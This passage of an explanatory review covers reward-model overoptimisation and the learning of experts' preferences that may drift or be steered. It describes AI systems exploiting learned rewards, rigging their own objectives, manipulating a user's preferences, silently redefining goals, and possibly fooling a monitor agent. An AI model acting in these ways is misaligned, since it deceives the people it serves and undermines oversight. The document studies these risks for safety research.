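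After one round, overoptimisation was severe, and the language model's true score fell below zero once it had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the versions that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at that distance, and the gap between learned and true scores had narrowed. However, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four whatever the researchers tried. The averages also showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of learned and true scores, the mismatch grew again in every round as the model moved far from its starting point.

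Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than keeping only the latest round's or drawing a sample from every round that was no larger than a single round's data. The sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by providing more data, up to 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. However, pooling makes each reward model take longer to train than the last.

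One thousand comparisons is also a small dataset to start from. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That threshold may not carry over, because the models and data were different. Still, a developer who starts with a large dataset may gain less from the second and third rounds than Wolf and colleagues did.

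### Restarting or continuing

At the start of each round, the developer can restart from the original language model or continue from the previous round's model. Restarting discards the optimisation done so far, which the new round has to recover, but it also removes any faults the model picked up from earlier, worse reward models. In the tests by Wolf and colleagues, restarting was the most reliable choice.

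Continuing saves that work and could in principle improve the model further, since each round builds on the last, but the models trained this way did not recover from early overoptimisation. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. By then their responses had become much less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with few distinct responses to select from and probably makes the next comparisons less informative.

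Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that starts each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and finishing models. Its results improved steadily, and more with the larger reward model, but it couldn't correct the runs that had gone most wrong. They suspect it might catch up with restarting after more rounds.

A system that searches for programs can recover from a wrong estimate more easily if it stores the programs it has tested. When new answers move the estimated weight from 0.6 back to 0.5, it can immediately rescore every stored program, and B returns to first place. The developer of a language model can undo its training in this way only if they have kept an earlier copy.

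### Ensembles and worst-case scores

Collecting new comparisons takes people's time, so researchers have looked for remedies that make better use of existing ones. One is to train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the average, the minimum (a worst-case score), or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Taking the minimum works well if the models err in different directions. Suppose one learned utility has a weight of 0.4 on time and another has 0.6. The minimum scores are then 0.54 for B, 0.48 for A and 0.45 for the 0.2-second program, so the search correctly picks B. If the weights are instead 0.6 and 0.7, the minimum scores are 0.624 for the 0.2-second program, 0.62 for A and 0.48 for B, so the search wrongly picks the 0.2-second program, as it would with a single model.

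Reward models often share errors because they are built on the same language model and trained on the same comparisons. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts a 2022 experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error, partly for this reason. It also notes that ensembles are more robust when the differences between their members begin at pretraining.

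Recent attempts to combine several reward models have had mixed results. In the tests by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, though, both the average and the minimum did nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. Wang and colleagues took the minimum of two reward models from different families, which should have made their errors less alike. Two other language models judged the result better than the starting model 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for training on a single reward model. Responses also became much longer. Only two runs used the ensemble, but taking the minimum cannot correct a fault that both reward models share, and neither of these could check facts.

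*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) analyses worst-case scores theoretically for methods without a separate reward model. Such theory can justify caution where the members of an ensemble disagree, but it can't ensure that they will disagree.

Correcting one known fault has not worked well either. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a length penalty kept responses short but lowered the judged win rate to 60 per cent. The 2024 study of methods without a reward model found that a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

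Collecting more comparisons is the best-supported remedy. When Wang and colleagues increased the training data from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000, the share of the gain in learned utility that reflected no real improvement fell from 42 to 17 per cent, measured by selecting the best of 64 responses without further training. Having the larger reward models score some of the responses during training also raised judged quality, provided the checks were frequent enough. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. It proposes a less resource-intensive update, in which the reward model uses information from inside the language model to adapt as that model changes. This may help the reward model adjust to new kinds of response, but it provides no new evidence about what people want.

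### When to stop

Stopping training early needs no extra reward models. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalising the model for moving away from the starting model had no benefit beyond that of stopping early, because the true score depended only on how far the model had moved. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

The learned utility doesn't show when the true utility has peaked, so the true utility has to be measured during optimisation to know when to stop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends judging the final system with human judgements kept out of training, together with safety tests and prompts designed to cause failures. If a model's win rate against a fixed rival falls from 66 to 62 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires about 2,250 independent judgements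 of each version. A developer who checks ten versions would need about 22,500. Using these judgements to train the reward model as well would save effort, but they would no longer be an independent check.

A search over programs can often avoid the problem by letting the expert choose from the tested programs at the end, as Lin and colleagues do. If B is among them, she can still choose it, although the error in the learned weight will have wasted some trials on programs that are fast but use a lot of memory. This protects her less if the error kept the search from testing any program like B, or if the measurements she sees don't reveal a fault such as a skipped input check.

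### What a simulated judge leaves out

None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here used people to measure the true utility. They usually used a larger reward model instead, so researchers could collect hundreds of thousands of labels and know the "true" score of every response.

A learned utility can be wrong in two ways. The reward model may fail to predict people's answers, and those answers may differ from what people would want if they had checked the facts or thought for longer. Only the first kind of error can appear with a simulated judge, because the judge defines the truth and its labels therefore contain no systematic errors. If human raters tend to prefer confident answers, a reward model that predicts them perfectly will still reward confidence, and pooling more comparisons from such raters will not correct this.

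Simulating random errors doesn't fill this gap. Aouad and colleagues repeated their test with noisy answers, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones, and the curve hardly changed. Random errors average out with enough data, but a shared bias does not. People might also tire or change their standards after seeing many responses, which a fixed judge doesn't simulate.

The judge and the reward models are also language models, so they may share blind spots. Wang and colleagues checked their two larger reward models against judges from other model families, and the judges agreed with them on about 86 per cent of pairs. This makes it less likely that the results depend on the quirks of one family, but it can't rule out a fault that all language models share.

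Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with simulated ones on tasks where the true score was known. For all but one of the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. The exception was a four-legged robot that learned to walk better from people than from the simulated judge, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, often matching a run with 40 per cent fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be due to mistakes, disagreements between raters and uneven working hours.

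## Whether the utility stays the same while it is being learned

If the programmer picks B over A in the first week of a project and A over B in the third, a system that assumes a fixed utility treats one of the answers as a mistake. That may be right, but three other explanations fit the same answers.

One possible explanation is that the other programs on the screen affected her choice, for instance because one of them was clearly worse than A. Another is that she learned what was achievable. Suppose her weight on time was 0.6 all along, but in the first week she expected to cut B's runtime from 7 seconds to 3. The faster B would have been worth 0.78 to her and A was worth 0.62, so she kept B. By the third week she knew that B would not get any faster. The current B was worth only 0.54 to her, so she switched to A. The last possibility is that her weight on time did rise, say from 0.5 to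 0.6.

What the system should do with her first answer depends on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | What would reveal it | What to do with the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | She also contradicts herself when the same question comes up minutes later | Keep it and collect more |
| Other options on display | Her answer changes with the display, and changes back | Keep it, with a record of the display |
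| Learning what is achievable | Her answer changes when she gets the facts | Keep it as a preference for the program she expected |
| Change in what she values | Her answer stays changed with the same facts and display | Discount it |

### Choices that go round in a circle

An expert with a fixed utility cannot prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, except by mistake. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such cycles. He used five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, and each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a probability 1/24 higher. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the probabilities only as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize, but between the first and the last by the probability, because that difference was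 clear. These choices together would form a cycle. From 18 students he selected eight who had shown this tendency in a trial session, and asked them to choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the eight cycled as he had predicted.

The programmer who ignores runtime differences of less than a second would have cyclic preferences for the same reason. But the experiment does not show how common such people are, because Tversky selected participants who showed this tendency. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, add that his conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. *Risky decision making* describes a related objection, that one person's answers may come from a mixture of preference orders.

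Suppose someone is in one of three moods equally often. She ranks the options X, Y, Z in the first mood, Y, Z, X in the second and Z, X, Y in the third. She never contradicts herself within a mood, but over many answers she picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two-thirds of the time each. There is a way to tell her from someone who really cycles. A person who always has some ranking, even a changing one, must satisfy

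$$P(X \succ Y) + P(Y \succ Z) - P(X \succ Z) \le 1,$$

because whenever she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, she also ranks X above Z. The three moods give exactly 1. A person with a real cycle who makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time gives 1.7.

In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was still lacking. But even if someone's preferences are transitive at every moment, her ranking may depend on her mood, in which case a system that fits one utility has no single utility to find.

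Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, distinguished real cycles from mistakes by presenting the same choices more than once. If a person errs on a question with probability $e$, two answers to it disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so disagreement 18 per cent of the time implies an error rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, a transitive person gives cyclic answers to three questions about 9 per cent of the time, but repeats the same cycle in a second round less than 1 per cent of the time. A person with a real cycle would show it in both rounds about 53 per cent of the time. Few participants repeated an intransitive pattern, and Birnbaum and Schmidt concluded that every participant might have been transitive.

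The strongest evidence on the other side comes from gambles designed to produce cycles. Suppose X pays 15 with a probability of two-thirds and 3 otherwise, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27 with a probability of one-third and 5 otherwise. X pays more than Y two-thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two-thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X 56 per cent of the time. Someone who picks whichever gamble is more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tested lotteries inspired by this paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choice. People's choices from larger sets of options were also systematically inconsistent with their choices from smaller sets.

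A programmer's preferences could also form a cycle if she judges programs on three criteria and always takes the one that is better on two of them. Suppose she follows such a cycle 90 per cent of the time. A fitted utility can order at most two of the three pairs correctly, so it predicts at most 63 per cent of her answers, even though she is very predictable. Cycles seem to be rare unless someone designs the options to produce them. They may be more common in a preference-based search than in everyday life, because the search concentrates on pairs where each option is better on some criterion.

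### Choosing one option and pricing the other higher

How a question is asked can also change how a person ranks the options. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports experiments in which people first chose between two bets with nearly the same average payoff. A typical pair offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 or a 33 per cent chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

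Random error does not explain this, because it would produce about as many reversals in the other direction, and those were rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. A choice has no natural starting point, so the amount to win matters less. They add that one need not call the behaviour irrational, but that it casts doubt on expected utility as a description of what people do.

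If the programmer has to say how many days of work each program is worth, she may start from its speed and adjust too little for memory. She then values A above B, although she would choose B. A system that pooled her valuations with her comparisons would fit a utility somewhere between the two orders, and more answers of both kinds would not resolve the disagreement. It would do better to ask for comparisons, because they resemble the decision she will make at the end of the search, which is to choose a program.

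### Experts whose criteria moved while they worked

These experiments used laboratory gambles that participants understood completely, but experts who judge software or designs are also finding out what there is to judge. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners who build products on language models to create automatic checks for a model that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and picks the checks that best agree with those marks. Each participant had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

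Shankar and colleagues observed what they call "criteria drift". People needed criteria to grade the outputs but changed those criteria as they graded. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. Another participant saw that the model sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into the name "Nike" and was no longer sure whether that was acceptable, saying "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

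Not all of this is a change in values. The participants who relaxed the rule on proper nouns may have always thought that more proper nouns were better, and only moved the line between good and bad once they knew what the model could do. They would then still rank the outputs in the same order, so their answers to comparisons would not have changed. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are especially unstable because they depend on where the line is. The new criteria are a more serious problem for a fitted utility, because the system cannot represent an objection to a fault that no local utility covers, whether the expert has just acquired the objection or always had it.

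One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. The participant had changed their mind, but the grades don't show it, so a check for contradictions would have overestimated the participant's consistency.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs in front of them, and any change to the model brings new outputs. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep refining the standard. This is a reasonable conjecture, but sessions of about an hour cannot confirm it, and they acknowledge that participants had too little time to repeat the process. Participants also did not answer the same questions again under controlled conditions, so the study gives no rate of random error to compare the drift with. When participants rated how well the final checks matched their own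 grades on a scale from 1 to 7, their scores ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. The scores were low mainly because people had been unsure of their own criteria while grading.

*The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022), a longer study, followed two 3D artists who used the paper's preference-driven optimiser in their daily work for three months. The optimiser simplifies 3D models, which consist of many small flat faces. The aim is a model with as few faces as possible that still looks much like the original. In each round, the system produces several simplified versions, an artist rates them, and the ratings determine the settings for the next round. The study reports that this process often did not converge on a satisfactory result.

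*The Human in the Infinite Loop*, a laboratory study with 20 participants, reports that optimisation from preferential choices has no mechanism for handling inconsistent and contradictory judgements. The system's results also influenced participants' next judgements, through mental shortcuts and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

Loss aversion alone can make someone give contradictory answers even if their weights never change. Suppose the programmer weighs runtime and memory equally but counts every loss double. If she currently has C, moving to A gains 0.4 on runtime and loses 0.3 on memory, for a net 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so she keeps C. If she currently has A, moving to C loses 0.4 on runtime and gains 0.3 on memory, for a net −0.40 + 0.15 = −0.25, so she keeps A. In a response model with one utility, this contradiction would count as noise. The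 search would also tend to stay wherever it started, because almost every alternative looks like a net loss to her. Presenting both programs as new, without marking the current one, might avoid some of this.

*Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (2022) reports how designers experienced a similar process using Bayesian optimisation. Once they had formed their own idea of a good design, they wanted to tell the optimiser about it. They also felt a loss of agency and expected every new proposal to improve on the last. An optimiser that explores will regularly disappoint them, since it tries some designs because it is uncertain about them. If a designer takes such a proposal as a sign that the system has misunderstood her, she may start to exaggerate her answers to correct it.

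Recent work with designers often still assumes a fixed utility. In *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025), the designer acts as the objective function, and the share of viewers who click on an advert serves as a constraint. If her taste shifts, only the objective is affected, because the constraint does not depend on her answers.

### When a fixed utility is close enough

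One can accept most of this evidence and still defend a fixed utility, on the grounds that the model only has to predict well enough to find a good program. The running example partly supports this defence. A's utility exceeds B's by $1.3w - 0.7$, so the two are equal at a weight of about 0.54. If the system keeps delivering B while her weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56, she loses only 0.03. She loses 0.08 if it rises to 0.60, and nothing if it rises from 0.30 to 0.50, because B is still the best of the four.

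A system would also usually get too few answers to learn a changing weight easily. If the weight rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and the logistic noise was 0.1, the system would need about 40 comparisons of A and B before the change and 40 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the 5 per cent significance level. Carefully chosen questions would reduce that number, but a model with fewer parameters can still be better when answers are scarce. Some apparent changes also disappear under a better model of how the expert responds, as De Peuter and colleagues found with the effects of a third option.

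To test its predictions, the system can set aside the latest tenth of the expert's answers. This is fairer than setting aside a random tenth, which comes from the same weeks as the rest and so hardly shows a slow drift in her utility. If the fixed utility predicts the latest answers as well as it predicts randomly selected ones, the system can keep using it.

A utility learned over a fixed set of objectives cannot represent a criterion the expert adds later. Suppose a programmer who has been comparing programs by runtime and memory begins to reject programs she cannot read. The system can fit her answers by raising the noise scale, but its utility still covers only runtime and memory, so it will never direct the search towards readable programs.

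### When the system gains by changing the objective

The changes described so far have been side effects, but a system that learns an objective and is then rewarded for satisfying it may have an incentive to cause them.

Suppose the programmer has not decided whether speed or readability matters more to her, and will end up caring about whichever the first samples make her notice. The system can write programs that score 0.95 on readability, but only 0.60 on speed. If it maximises the learned utility of the program it finally delivers, it will show her readable samples first because readability is easier to satisfy, even though nothing about her project favours readability.

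Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define when this is possible. Let $h$ be the complete record of what the system did and what it observed, and let $P(U \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process then assigns to each candidate utility $U$. The average learned utility after $h$ is

$$\bar U_h = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U.$$

The process is unriggable if the expected value of $\bar U_h$, calculated from any point in the process, is the same whatever policy the system follows from there. Otherwise it is riggable. In the example, $\bar U_h$ becomes the utility for readability if the system shows readable samples first and the utility for speed if it shows fast ones first, so the process is riggable.

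A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. Here a fact about the world, which the system cannot alter, settles the utility or at least the probability of each utility, and the record only provides evidence about that fact. If $\mu$ stands for the possible states of the world, the process must satisfy

$$P(U \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(U \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The programmer would fit this description if, say, her choice depended only on whether other people will have to maintain the code, and she would give the same answer no matter which samples she had seen. Learning her utility would then be ordinary updating on evidence.

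Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a system that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and gets its reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half after the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the system will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

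Their main example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as its objective. Becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor 1. If the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its objective by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if this lowers its reward by 1 under either objective, because that leaves 9, while asking the father leads to only 1. The child accepts a guaranteed loss to get the objective with the higher reward.

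Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has this danger, in the sense that some relabelling of the utilities makes the best policy accept a guaranteed loss of this kind. The scale of a learned utility matters here, because comparisons do not fully determine it. In the programming example, rescaling so that the best achievable program scores 1 on either objective would remove the incentive. But the system would have to know in advance what was achievable, and the order of the samples would still determine which objective the programmer ended up with.

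Simple learning agents were also trained on a version of the career example, set in a grid of 12 squares. The agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 with every move. The mother's answer counted as correct. The standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it reached first, while the comparison agent used the answer the mother would have given, whether or not it asked her.

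| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, true reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walked to the mother for an answer that was already certain. In the second, it took the money without asking either parent, because asking would have removed its 50% chance of the banker's reward. In the third, it asked the father because he was nearer. By its own estimate, it did better than the comparison agent in the second and third cases.

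The comparison agent illustrates the proposed remedy, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable by tying the objective to what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an envelope. If a system is told to maximise whatever objective someone writes in the envelope in an hour's time, it can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what the person would have written had nobody switched the system on. For the programmer, the default might be to show her a fixed, varied sequence of samples, and the system would aim for the utility she would have reported after seeing them.

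The drawback is that somebody has to define in advance what the default is and what counts as an answer. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is awkward for the constructive view, according to which the objective should take shape during the work.

A system that treats the expert's utility as fixed, as the method of Lin and colleagues does, does not choose questions in order to change it, but the questions may change it by accident. The risk is probably greater for a system that learns by trial and error from many experts' final approval, because training reinforces any order of samples that raises approval, even if nobody has modelled how experts change their minds.

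### Whose preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from the same problem but doubt that a better definition will solve it. In their model, a person's state of mind, $\theta$, can change over time, and the system can influence it. Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so a person can evaluate the same action differently in different states of mind.

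Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom every further exposure is worth 100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, exposing him gives a positive total from the third step onwards. Under his original preferences, Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he later came to like it.

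They compared eight objectives that a designer might choose instead.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Changing the view early brings approval later, as with Bob |
| The final view | The person's earlier views count for nothing |
| The initial view | First opinions become permanent |
| The views the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help the person improve on them |
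| The view at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often only inaction is left |
| The view of the next step alone | Clickbait still pays, and the system can do less |
| One view that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which one that is |
| Every view the person could come to hold, each compared with inaction | Often only inaction is left |

Serving a person's initial view can even lead them to reject it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

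The last objective in the table is the most careful. It allows a policy only if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_\theta] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}[R_\theta] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

with rewards added up over the whole interaction. Suppose the programmer now has C, and her weight on time could come to be either 0.5 or 0.6. A and B are both worth more to her than C at either weight, so the system may deliver either, but the rule does not say which. Now suppose she already has a program that takes 4 seconds and 400 megabytes, which is worth 0.60 at any weight. A is worse than this program at a weight of 0.5 and B is worse at 0.6, so the rule excludes both. If her weight really has become 0.6, she misses a small improvement.

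Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general solution, partly because the same mathematics can describe both manipulation and education. If the story about Bob involved something worthwhile that he only learned to appreciate with experience, the numbers could be identical and the influence might seem desirable. The programmer may come to value readability because she has had to repair unreadable code, or because the system chose flattering examples. Her answers before and after the change could be the same in both cases. Someone has to judge which influences are legitimate, and more data about her preferences will not replace that judgement, because the analysis already assumes complete knowledge of every reward function and of how the person moves between them.

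Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem. A short horizon rules out slow forms of influence and gives the system less time to benefit from others, but it also makes the system overlook long-term harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues use small, artificial examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often a real system would steer a real expert. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

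### Safeguards against a shifting objective

Because Dutta and colleagues let the system help form the objective, they must address this risk directly. They accept that there may be no general solution, and note that language models that fail to reach a goal have sometimes redefined it to make it easier. They suggest three safeguards. The expert's preferences should override the system's when the two conflict. A second AI agent, which the system cannot manipulate, should alert the expert to any change in the objective that the system did not clearly communicate. Developers could also write rules for forming the objective, such as a requirement to announce every change, and train the system on synthetic examples that follow them.

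Giving priority to the expert's preferences settles an open disagreement between her and the system. For example, if the system has replaced "runs in under five seconds" with "runs in under ten", she can insist on the original. The rule gives much less protection if the system has steered her preferences, because she then agrees with it, as when the samples she has seen lead her to believe that readability matters most. Giving priority to her earlier preferences would guard against this, but it would also disregard anything she learned during the work.

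Requiring the system to announce changes to the objective has a similar limit. This helps when the objective is written down and the system edits it. But if the system only chooses which programs to show the expert, there may be no edit to announce, and she experiences the change in what she wants as her own. An honest announcement can also persuade her, since it usually comes with a reason.

The monitor is the most promising of the three because it could watch the system's behaviour as well as the wording of the objective, but its task is still difficult. If it raised an alarm whenever the programmer contradicted an earlier answer, noise alone would set it off in nearly half of repeated comparisons of A and B, and she would soon ignore it. To recognise steering, the monitor needs an estimate of what she would have wanted if the system had not steered her, for instance from sessions in which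 the system shows samples in random order. Relying on the monitor also means assuming that the first agent cannot manipulate it, but two agents built on the same language model might accept the same bad reason for changing an objective.

Dutta and colleagues propose these safeguards as research directions and report no tests of them. They note that alignment training has reduced other risks of generative AI, which is some reason to expect the third safeguard to help. Developers can train a model to announce changes it makes to a written goal, because they can check whether it did so. But it is much harder to label training examples of legitimate and illegitimate influence on an expert who is still making up her mind.
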